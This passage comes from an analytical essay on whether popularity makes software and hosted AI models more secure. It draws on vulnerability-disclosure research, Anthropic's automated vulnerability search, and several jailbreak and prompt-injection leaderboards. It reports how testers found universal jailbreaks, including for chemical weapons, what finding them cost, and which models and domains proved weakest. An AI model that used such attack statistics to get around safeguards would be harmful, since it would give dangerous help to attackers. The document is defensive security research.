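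The studies of developers reveal little about a model's weights, because developers don't write the weights file by file and a model has no equivalent of a kernel file that nine people have edited. The studies are more relevant to the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that runs it and the tools that let an assistant read email or make payments. Developers build much of this software from the same kinds of packages that Zahan and Williams studied, and its vulnerability records have the same biases.

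The number of skilled people who test a model is probably a better measure of scrutiny than the number of people who use it. Google's invitation-only event in Tokyo supports this, as does the Chromium finding about experienced reviewers, which may be the most useful finding for AI.

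## Whether attention leads to repairs

Finding a flaw makes a program safer only if somebody repairs it and users install the repair before an attacker finds the same flaw. If attention led steadily to repairs, a program would get safer the longer people used it, because they would find the easy flaws first and leave only the difficult ones. Ordinary bugs follow this pattern, but vulnerabilities seem not to, at least in the first months after a release.

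### The honeymoon effect

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including Windows, Linux and the main web browsers. They used public databases and security bulletins to date the disclosure of more than 30,000 vulnerabilities. For each release, they compared the time from release to the first reported vulnerability with the time from the first to the second. They said a release had a "honeymoon" if the first wait was longer.

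Honeymoons occurred in 431 of the releases, or 62%. The median release went 110 days before its first reported vulnerability. The median ratio of that wait to the wait between the first and second vulnerabilities was 1.54, or 1.8 for major releases.

If reports arrived at random and at a steady rate, half the releases would have a honeymoon and the median ratio would be 1. If people were running out of easy flaws to find, fewer than half would. So 62% departs from the usual pattern of bugs, but it hardly justifies the claim that new software "overwhelmingly" enjoys a honeymoon. The share ranged from 49% for releases in 2004 to 71% for those in 2002.

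The best evidence about the cause comes from reused code. In 77% of cases, the first flaw reported in a release was also present in an earlier version. It had gone unreported through at least one earlier release, which suggests it wasn't easy to find. Clark and colleagues think that attackers need time to learn how a program works and that old code gives them a head start. The honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was in new code as when it was in old code.

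Windows XP shows how long this learning can continue. People reported 28 vulnerabilities in XP in its first year. Six years after its release, when its successor, Vista, was new, they reported 119 in XP in a year.

Clark and colleagues conclude that early in a release's life, attackers' familiarity with a program matters more than the quality of its code. This is plausible, but they didn't measure familiarity directly. They acknowledge that finding the first flaw might attract other people to the program, or produce tools that make the second flaw easier to find.

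Their figures also aren't quite consistent. The median ratio was 1.23 for open-source releases and 1.48 for closed-source ones, so the median for the whole sample should normally fall between those two, but theirs is 1.54. Some new versions contained flaws already disclosed in older ones. When Clark and colleagues took these into account, the median ratio fell to 1.0, so the typical honeymoon disappeared. The effect is probably real for new versions without known flaws, but its size is uncertain.

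The honeymoon effect cuts both ways for obscure software. Suppose people need 10,000 hours of study to find the first flaw in a program and 5,000 hours for each one after that. A popular program that gets 100 hours of study a day has its first reported flaw after 100 days and another every 50 days. An obscure program that gets one hour a day has no reported flaws for 27 years. Its record looks perfect the whole time, yet an attacker who is willing to spend 10,000 hours on it could break it as easily as the popular one. (Clark and colleagues couldn't test this, because all 38 of their programs were popular.)

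Hosted AI models may be in their honeymoon period for most of the time they are in use. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from first place on OpenRouter to outside the top ten in about six weeks, much less than 110 days. A lack of reported jailbreaks for a model that new may only mean that nobody has studied it for long. But if jailbreaks for the previous version still work on the new one, the new version has no honeymoon period.

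### How few people look

Heartbleed, the flaw that went unnoticed in OpenSSL for two years, let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. After its discovery in April 2014, Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, said that the people who could have checked the code "weren't really looking". Those who ran OpenSSL on their servers had little reason to look, since it worked for them. Two years wasn't unusually long, since GitHub estimated in 2020 that a vulnerability in open-source code typically goes undetected for about four years.

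In *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?*, Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues (2021) identified who had reported 4,756 vulnerabilities in Linux, PHP, the Apache web server and Mozilla's programs, which include the Firefox browser. Over about two decades, these four very popular projects had 2,193 reporters in total, counting each team as one. About 20% of the reporters, or roughly 440, made around 80% of the reports.

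At Mozilla, 22% of reporters made 78% of the reports, while at Apache 41% made 59%. Mozilla's ten most productive reporters had typically stayed for more than eight years and took about three years to reach their peak. Linux's ten most productive reporters had typically stayed for three years. A project can therefore depend heavily on a few experts, and losing some of them could hurt its security even if it kept all its users.

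In Linux and Mozilla, however, about half the people who reported a vulnerability each year had never reported one before. Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that projects need both dedicated experts and many occasional reporters. Raymond was right that a large community finds flaws a small team would miss, but that community is a tiny fraction of a program's users. Only 83 of the reporters had found flaws in more than one of the four projects, so experts who know one program well don't automatically examine others.

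Experts can miss a simple mistake for decades, even when they examine code closely. In 1998 the security engineer Niels Provos added a feature to OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers examine its code unusually closely. Although he had reviewed the code himself, it contained a flaw that could crash the system. The flaw stayed there for 27 years until an AI model found it in 2026, as Provos (2026) recounts in *The day after the zero-days*.

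### The search with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found Provos's mistake, in April 2026. It can find unknown vulnerabilities and write working exploits for them without human help. Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release generally and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

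Who benefited first depended largely on popularity. According to Help Net Security (2026), the first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The programs named on its public dashboard include Linux, OpenSSL, the PostgreSQL database and the office software LibreOffice. One serious flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker run a fake website for a bank.

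The searches produced far more flaws than people could deal with. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had a list of 37,966 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, the people who look after the projects, and knew of fixes for 629. Openwall (2026) preserves the dashboard's figures from May, which allow a comparison:

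| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share with a patch doubled, but Anthropic sent more than six new reports for every additional patch. Part of this gap exists because Anthropic sent many of the reports shortly before the November count, and maintainers need time to write fixes. But maintainers were already struggling to keep up in the spring. Techzine reports that by May they had patched only 75 of the 530 most serious flaws Anthropic had sent them, and that some had asked the company to slow down. A patch for a serious flaw took about two weeks on average.

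The 94.2% figure includes flaws that other people had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could rarely reach the faulty code. The firms first checked the findings that seemed most serious, so the remaining 31,590 may be less reliable. Anthropic also reported 3,225 flaws to maintainers without the firms checking them.

VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, is more critical. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), it counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists about a fifth of all findings. Fifteen of these fixes were new since September. VulnCheck also found 1,654 duplicates in the ledger, and only two of the 442 CVEs it could trace to Anthropic had been used in known attacks.

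That last number could mean that the flaws were unimportant, or that defenders found them before attackers did. The difference between 217 and 629 is harder to interpret, because one counts ledger entries and the other includes every fix Anthropic knows about. On either count, developers have fixed only a small fraction of the flaws the search found, in programs that are mostly well known and widely used.

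### What happened at curl

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the download tool curl, has dealt with both good and bad machine-written reports. heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* (2026) describes how he complained for a year about poor AI-written bug reports and closed curl's bug bounty on HackerOne. So the stories about curl's maintainers drowning in bad reports were true. (The project later went back to taking reports through HackerOne, but without offering rewards.)

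By October 2026 Anthropic claimed that this problem had largely passed. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it wrote that maintainers had gone from receiving "mostly slop" to high-quality reports. It added that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in a standard academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

Stenberg's own experience is more mixed, as Mythos found only one real vulnerability in curl in May, and it was minor. Security Affairs quotes his conclusion that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", since he saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. But curl was an unusually hard test, because it is one of the most thoroughly audited C programs and people had already run many automated tools on it. The result may be good evidence that scrutiny makes software more secure when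 maintainers repair the flaws it finds.

A single search by a very capable model had evidently left many flaws in curl for others to find. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg announced that the release of 14 October would fix 22 vulnerabilities. One was serious enough that the team brought the release forward by a few weeks.

Later that month curl joined OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that repeatedly scans open-source projects and sends them the results. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* dates the first message to 5 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), curl received 45 reports. Of the first 34 that Stenberg analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor ones.

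That 56% rejection rate may differ from the 94.2% that Anthropic reports because maintainers have to check the scanner's findings themselves, and because the security firms count some bugs as real that a maintainer wouldn't treat as vulnerabilities. Up to 15 of the 34 reports could be genuine vulnerabilities, and some probably are, so these reports are better than the slop of 2025, but somebody at curl still had to read all 34.

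### Cheap searches and obscure programs

Provos rediscovered his own flaw with several other models, including GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. He estimates that examining a program this way costs from tens of dollars to a few hundred. A flaw is easier to find when you know it exists, so this result doesn't prove that GLM matches Mythos. But Provos also reports that GLM found flaws in a widely used library without human guidance, and he advises defenders to assume attackers have the same ability.

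If he is right, language models are already removing the protection that obscurity gives, as Carlini and colleagues predicted they could. In the earlier example, the need for 10,000 hours of study protected the obscure program for decades. That protection ends if a machine can do the equivalent work in a day for $100 and someone has a reason to run it.

The same machine can help the program's owner. Suppose an obscure program has 40 flaws, and a $100 search finds 20 of them. If the owner searches first and fixes all 20, an attacker who uses the same tool will probably find little, because the tool tends to find the same flaws. If the owner never searches, an attacker can find 20 flaws for $100. If the owner searches but fixes only two a month, the repairs take ten months, and an attacker can use the remaining flaws until then. Cheap searching therefore helps obscure programs that have an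 active maintainer and harms those that don't.

So far, the free searches have mostly gone to important code. Stenberg describes OSS Scanner as a service for "critical" projects, and someone at the project has to ask to join, so programs abandoned years ago are unlikely to take part. Anthropic's list includes some specialised software, such as libass, which displays subtitles, but it has only 680 projects, while the study of PHP alone covered 381,993 packages.

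Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that searching for flaws can make an organisation less secure if it has no process for fixing what it finds. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* says that for most organisations, installing existing patches matters more than looking for new flaws. Attackers can also learn from a published patch where the flaw was, and Provos argues that they are turning this information into attacks faster while users install patches no faster than before. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC expects a "patch wave", a rush of updates for all types of software. Organisations with few staff will struggle to keep up, whether their software is popular or obscure.

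One solution is to make repairs that cover many flaws at once, including those nobody has found. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic tried this on 25 major open-source projects. Claude looked for code that strangers could reach but had no need to, rather than for individual mistakes. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, had 4,500 lines of experimental code that anyone could reach before logging in, even though the feature was off by default. Its developers then blocked access to about a fifth of the code before login, which made any undiscovered flaws in that part much harder to attack.

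### How developers repair a model

A jailbreak is harder to fix than a flaw in curl because a language model rarely has a single faulty line of code to correct. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that flaws in these systems are often harder to pin down than ordinary vulnerabilities but can be easy to exploit.

A developer can train the model to refuse similar requests, add a filter, or try to make the model forget dangerous information, which researchers call unlearning. A filter is usually quicker to change than the model. These repairs make an attack less likely to succeed but rarely make it impossible.

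A developer therefore has to test a repair statistically. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models, 2025) recommends that people who report a flaw in a model's answers state how often the bad answers appear. The same measurement can show whether a repair worked, but it takes many attempts. If a jailbreak still works 1% of the time after a repair, there is a 37% chance that it will fail in all of a developer's first 100 attempts. The developer would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

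A repair also has to stop more than the exact attack that prompted it, which may be difficult. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which is one reason it doesn't run a disclosure programme for them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues instead that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

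Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he has seen more of these repairs than most outsiders. But he and Barton-Cooper give no figures for how long the repairs last or how many new jailbreaks get past them. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as a fix, since a company can block a known attack quickly and still have no general solution.

The developer also has to avoid blocking harmless requests, which is hard because attacks are so rare. In the earlier example, a model has 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. If a new filter stops 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks one harmless conversation in 1,000, it stops 950 attacks a day but also blocks about 100,000 harmless conversations. Biologists and security researchers would probably be affected most, since their ordinary questions look most like attacks. A developer can make the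 filter less strict, but then more attacks get through. A patch for curl can break things too, but it doesn't normally require a tradeoff between stopping attackers and serving everyone else.

This could make the developer of a popular model slower to repair it. The share of conversations that the filter interrupts doesn't depend on popularity, but a developer with many paying customers has more to lose if they leave. But heavy use also provides many more harmless conversations for testing the filter before switching it on, if the developer's privacy rules allow this.

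### The British advice on reporting jailbreaks

In September 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and the NCSC asked, in their post *From bugs to bypasses*, how much of the software industry's system for reporting flaws would work for reporting ways around an AI model's safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they welcomed the idea of inviting the public to report jailbreaks but warned that a reporting programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

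They advised developers to look for weaknesses themselves and deal with what they find before inviting outsiders to look. They also wanted a clear definition of success and reports that staff can easily track and reproduce. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* also reports their warning that a developer without mature security management may not handle the reports properly. Open-source maintainers now face the same problem.

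The institute and the NCSC listed how to repair a reported weakness as an open research question. They also listed how to judge the severity of a jailbreak without knowing where people will use the model. The same jailbreak might be harmless in a recipe chatbot and dangerous in one that can run code. They also asked how companies should cooperate when one jailbreak works on several models. A repair by the developer of the most popular model helps the others only if somebody tells their developers.

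Many developers would have trouble receiving such a warning. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% gave outsiders no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

Large companies can be unresponsive too. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak that had gotten a model made by xAI, Elon Musk's company, to give detailed instructions for a chemical weapon. He sent the evidence to xAI's address for such reports and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid answering because a written record that they knew of a danger could later help someone sue them.

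Outside pressure seems to have led Anthropic to open a reporting channel for jailbreaks related to hacking. The company opened it after the American government reportedly had access to Claude Fable 5 suspended over the model's hacking abilities. Anyone can use the channel without signing a secrecy agreement, and can report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and its programme for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons remains much more restricted.

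Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to collect reports, pass them to every affected developer and publish how long each model takes to repair. With those repair times, anyone could check whether popular models get fixed faster than obscure ones.

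## Whether hosted models' resistance follows use or spending on defence

The UK AI Security Institute, which has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023, thinks a system's resistance to attack depends mostly on the effort and resources its developer puts into building, testing and deploying defences. If that is right, a model with few users could be much harder to break than one with a billion users because its developer did more to defend it.

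### Why the institute credits effort

The institute published its evidence in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Its experts pose as attackers and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. With such a jailbreak, they get answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The experts broke the first system in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but they took more than 7 hours to break the second and had to invent a new attack. The institute doesn't name the systems, so outsiders can't tell which had more users or whether they came from the same company.

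The comparison may also understate the progress. Davies (2025), describing his team's work at the institute in *State of Jailbreaks*, says that attackers find more sophisticated methods every time defenders improve. An expert's seven hours on the second system therefore probably amounted to a stronger attack than seven hours on the first would have.

More capable models were a little harder to jailbreak, but nowhere near 40 times harder, in a public contest the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan. The institute compared the success rate of attacks on each model with the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.31, so differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance.

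Popular models tend to be capable, so if capability made a model hard to break, they could look secure for a reason unrelated to their users. The contest results suggest that capability has only a small effect. But the institute didn't compare resistance with the number of users, so it hasn't directly tested whether popular models are more secure.

The institute's best evidence that effort matters comes from attacks on a single model. Davies says his team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak it for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The model had the same users and developer in both cases, so its popularity can't explain the thirtyfold difference. Davies credits the developer's deliberate work on biology. Biology may also be easier to defend, which would explain some of the difference. The institute notes that developers can more easily block a type of request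 when it has few harmless uses.

Davies's team also found that the latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to break, while those from others took about 5 hours.

The institute doesn't report what any company spent on defence. Its experts have helped OpenAI and Anthropic fix their defences, so they know far more about the companies' efforts than most people do. But if we infer that a developer tried hard because its model resisted attack for seven hours, no result could count against the theory that resistance follows spending. A proper test would need budgets or staff numbers collected before anyone attacked the models.

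### FAR.AI's test of four models

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked the flagship models of four companies under nearly identical conditions in June and July 2026. They did the work for FAR.AI, the nonprofit that produced the $58 estimate for Grok 4.5. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced attacker designed the other 500.

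They aimed the attacks at five domains, each with 72 harmful requests: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in three rounds. An attack first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. Attacks that passed both rounds were tried on all 72 requests, and those that worked on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

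| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 0 | 0 | 18 | 63 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | 0 | 0 | 231 | 385 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | $278 | $58 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, even though the expert hadn't designed them specifically for Grok.

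An automated grader classified each answer by whether it helped the attacker. Timm and colleagues checked 600 of these classifications by hand and found that the grader had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but had missed 23.6% of successes. The true totals for Gemini and Grok are therefore probably higher. The grader could also have missed successes against the other two models, but an error of that size is unlikely to hide hundreds of universal jailbreaks.

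### How FAR.AI calculated the cost

The $58 for Grok is a simple average. It is the amount FAR.AI spent on random attacks against Grok, divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,700. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and some of the 63 were minor variations on others. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would expect to spend before finding the first one:

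**expected cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate attack × candidates tried before one succeeds**

In this calculation, the attacker first tries each candidate attack on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. He needs about 103 attempts to be confident that a surviving candidate works on three quarters of requests. He has to test many candidates when working attacks are rare or are near copies of one another. For example, if one distinct candidate in 50 works, each candidate takes ten attempts on average and each attempt costs 20 cents, the expected cost of finding a working attack is 50 × 10 × $0.20, or $100.

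By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain, except in biology, where no attack on either model was universal. An attacker who skipped the quick first check would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

The methods rank the four models in the same order but the domains in different orders. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists hacking as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, whereas the fuller calculation makes it the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. The dollar figures are useful for comparing models, but $58 is not a precise price.

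The $14,200 is an estimate based on a statistical rule of thumb, because FAR.AI found no successful attacks to divide the cost by. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work. An attacker should then expect to need at least 333 attempts, which Timm and colleagues converted into dollars. Measured by the share of attacks that work, the gap between Grok and the two strongest models is at least 21-fold (63 in 1,000 against fewer than 3), which is large but well below the hundredfold gap in cost.

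The same $14,200 appears for Grok and Gemini in biology. Providers charge different prices, so the figure should vary between models, and FAR.AI seems to have applied a common one. It measures how much searching FAR.AI did, and we can't use it to tell whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger.

The calculation leaves out the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, which an ordinary criminal wouldn't have, and the cost of having accounts banned. Bans may matter little, as *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, describes resellers who make them cheap to get around. FAR.AI also didn't check whether the answers were accurate enough to help anyone build a weapon.

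FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's refusals, which are often the most effective against well-defended models. This explains how FAR.AI could find no universal jailbreak in two models when the institute has found one in every system it tested. According to The Cognitive Revolution, breaking OpenAI's or Anthropic's models takes a determined expert weeks.

### Popularity and the four results

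Popularity doesn't match these results very well. By late 2026 OpenAI had roughly thirty times as many weekly users as Anthropic had customers, and more than three times its share of requests on OpenRouter, yet the two companies' models did equally well. Google builds Gemini into its search engine and Android phones, so it almost certainly reaches many more people than Anthropic does, but its model was broken for $278. Grok, which comes with the social network X, was the weakest.

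Wealth doesn't match either. Google could easily afford whatever Anthropic spends on safeguards.

But four well-known models are too few to establish a correlation or rule one out. Even if the two most popular models had been the two that resisted the attacks, that result would occur by chance one time in six. The adoption figures also date from several months after the tests, and they cover each company's users rather than each model's.

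The models' release dates also differ. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June and the other three, which were newer, two weeks later. This difference probably isn't the main reason for Gemini's poor result, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it tested in the same week as Gemini.

A bigger problem is that FAR.AI tested no obscure hosted model, so its results can't show whether obscure models are weaker than popular ones.

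Gemini and Grok had no universal jailbreaks in biology but dozens or more across the other domains. The expert's attacks produced ten biological jailbreaks in an earlier version, Grok 4.3, and none in Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. Grok's developer can evidently harden a model in one area without hardening it in others.

Gleave says on The Cognitive Revolution that every developer started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it. He adds that the line between harmless and dangerous questions is clearer in biology than in chemistry, where making a weapon uses many of the same methods as ordinary industry.

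He also says he reported serious universal jailbreaks to different developers. One replied that the problem was "not on our roadmap", while another treated a similar finding as its most urgent kind of problem. This is one person's account, and he doesn't name the developers, but it is some of the most direct evidence that companies make different choices about similar flaws.

### Other leaderboards

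Several companies and research groups publish their own rankings, and most agree with FAR.AI about which models are at the top and bottom. F5 Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security products, reported in July that the latest flagship models had become similar in capability but not in security. Their average performance ranged from about 38% to 53%, while their security scores ranged from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3. A month later, according to F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026), Claude Fable 5 entered the ranking in first place and Grok 4.5 in last.

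F5 added models from MiniMax, a smaller Chinese developer, in the same month. If Grok 4.5 came last on the list, the MiniMax models did better than a model from a far more famous company.

XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives another example of a popular model that did badly. Doubao is the model behind one of the most popular chatbots in China, and version 1.8 scored 12% on "worst-case safety", presumably the share of requests on which a model stays safe whichever attack the testers use. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 82%, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 4%.

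A test of six cheap models comes closer to including a small provider, though the figures come second-hand from AInauten's *Show HN* and deserve some caution. An automated attacker had to spend an average of $10.21 to break an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and $1.15 for one built on GPT-5.4 Nano. Agents built on the other four models, from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, were all broken for less than $1. Mistral has a tiny fraction of Google's users, but its model fell into the same lowest group as Google's and the one from DeepSeek, whose models were the most used on OpenRouter in October.

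The ranking that disagrees most is 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings*, which covers 26 models. Attacks succeeded most often against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (36%) and Grok 4.20 (34%), compared with an average of 7.2% across all the models. 0DIN tested older versions than FAR.AI did, which could explain part of the disagreement.

0DIN's choice of attacks could explain more of it, since its test consists of jailbreaks that outside researchers discovered. If many of those researchers were looking for flaws in ChatGPT, the test would contain many attacks that work on OpenAI's models, and those models would do worse than equally weak ones that nobody had studied. The same reporting bias makes popular software look flawed, and it could affect 0DIN's test even though it runs the same attacks on every model.

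Rankings also change with the type of attack. In December, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers taking control of it within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind, and open-weight models generally did worse.

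Google went from a poor result on jailbreaks in July to the best result on prompt injection in December. It was hugely popular in both months, so popularity alone doesn't explain the difference. Google may give priority to prompt injection, where the victims are its own customers, or Gemini 4 may be better defended against every kind of attack. Running FAR.AI's test on Gemini 4 would show which.

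None of these rankings establishes how well models with very few users resist attack, because even the least-known developers in them, Mistral and MiniMax, are prominent companies.

### Whether hardening accumulates

At least one of Anthropic's recent models was easier to break than the version before it, which shouldn't happen if use hardens models.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three hosted models with the same 7,826 harmful requests. Franco used two types of attack on all three: an automated search that adapts to the model's refusals, and a single persuasive rewording. Five AI judges from different companies reviewed the apparent successes, and Franco counted only those that at least four judges confirmed.

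| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

Fable 5 resisted attacks clearly better than Opus 4.8, but attacks succeeded against its successor, Fable 5.1, three times as often as against Fable 5 and more often than against Opus 4.8.

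Fable 5's rate of 2.72% is compatible with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks, while Franco counted single successes across ten categories, including fraud and hate speech. Franco also used adaptive attacks. When Franco tried fixed attacks that only disguise a request, 17 of 46,956 worked on Fable 5.

Part of Fable 5's advantage came from how often it gave no reply. Among attempts that got a reply, the adaptive search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, so the gap nearly disappears. An attack that gets no reply still fails, so the missing replies did make Fable 5 more secure. But they probably frustrate honest users too, so a developer with many customers may make the next version answer more often, which would make it easier to break.

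The difference between the models under persuasive rewording is harder to explain away. Among attempts that got a reply, the rewording worked 0.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

The main weakness of the comparison is that Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after Fable 5, with a different AI model writing the attacks. A better attacker would make Fable 5.1 look worse than it is. Franco replies that a better attacker should succeed more often on every subject, yet the search's success rate on requests about child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since the new attacker could be better at some subjects and worse at others. Franco relies on the direction of the change and regards its size as uncertain. Testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle the question.

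Fable 5.1 did worst in areas that developers have probably worked on least. Attacks succeeded on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation but only 1.2% of those about cybersecurity. Timm and colleagues note that developers have worked hardest to defend against biological weapons and hacking. The success rate on cybersecurity requests had been 9.2% for Opus 4.8, so both Fable models kept most of the improvement there. This fits the institute's view that resistance depends on where a developer focuses its effort.

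Over a longer period the trend looks better. Timm and colleagues say that Anthropic's and OpenAI's current safeguards have proved much more robust than their early ones, which they attribute to more than a year of repeated testing and repair. OpenAI's *Safety Overview GPT-6 Astra* calls the company's newest flagship model significantly more robust than earlier ones, though a company's description of its own product is weaker evidence than an outside test.

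Outside tests show smaller improvements. F5's *Adversarial Poetry and the Efficacy of AI Guardrails* (December 2025) gave GPT-5.1 a security score of around 70, compared with 66–68 for earlier versions, and Gemini 3 about 50, compared with the low 40s. F5 also warned that updates can accidentally make a model less safe.

Progress may be uneven partly because a developer can reuse a filter from one version to the next but has to train each new model to refuse again. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, which covers 15 hosted models, recommends measuring attack success rates for every release and checking for regressions before deploying it.

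### Whether adoption pays for the defences

Popularity could make models more secure even if everything the institute says about effort is true, because revenue from customers may pay for the defences. In that case, use and spending are parts of the same process. A study that compared only developers with equal defence budgets would find that popularity made no difference, even if popularity had brought in all the money for them.

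How much popularity helps then depends on the share of revenue a developer spends on defence. Suppose a popular developer earns $10 billion a year and spends 0.1% of it on safeguards, or $10 million. A less popular one earns $1 billion and spends 2%, or $20 million. Either could afford to spend more if it had more customers, so adoption helps both. But the smaller company spends twice as much and, other things being equal, has the more secure model.

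Some of the evidence supports this account. The two companies whose models withstood FAR.AI's attacks both earn billions of dollars a quarter, and a year of building and testing filters requires a lot of skilled staff. No little-known developer has yet matched them in a test.

The order of events fits less well with adoption as the main cause. Timm and colleagues note that Anthropic deployed its Constitutional Classifiers with a new model in May 2025, and OpenAI its layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. OpenAI had far more users, so we might have expected it to go first. But the gap was only two months, and both companies had rich investors who could pay for defences before customers did.

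Revenue also cannot explain differences within a single company. A model that takes 5 hours to break on biology requests and 10 minutes on others has the same customers in both cases. More money might have allowed its developer to defend everything, but it still chose to start with biology.

Developers also spend more on defence when a model becomes more dangerous. OpenAI says it significantly strengthened its protections for GPT-6 Astra because, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. That danger would exist even if only a thousand people used the model. Greater capability can therefore give a developer a reason to spend on resistance, although the contest data showed that capability alone doesn't make a model resistant.

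Among large companies, priorities seem to explain differences in resistance better than popularity does. These companies can all afford good safeguards, but some have chosen not to build them for every domain. A small developer may not be able to pay for a year of work on filters, so revenue from more customers might make a real difference to its security. Adoption could therefore matter much more for small developers than for large ones.

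A small developer can save money by copying existing defences. FAR.AI says that other companies have publicly described and deployed defences against every weakness it found. The small developer would still have to build and test them, and Gleave estimates that safeguards take roughly a year to become ready for use.

The missing comparison, with little-used hosted models, would be fairly cheap. FAR.AI's random attacks on Grok cost about $3,700, so running them against ten such models would cost around $37,000 at similar prices, plus staff costs. To separate the effect of popularity from that of spending, FAR.AI would also have to ask each developer how many users it has and how much it spends on defence.

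## Whether wide use makes open-weight models more secure

Heavy use can make a hosted model more secure because its developer sees the attacks and can repair the model for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can't see attacks on the copies that other people run or repair those copies, so the connection between use and security is much weaker.

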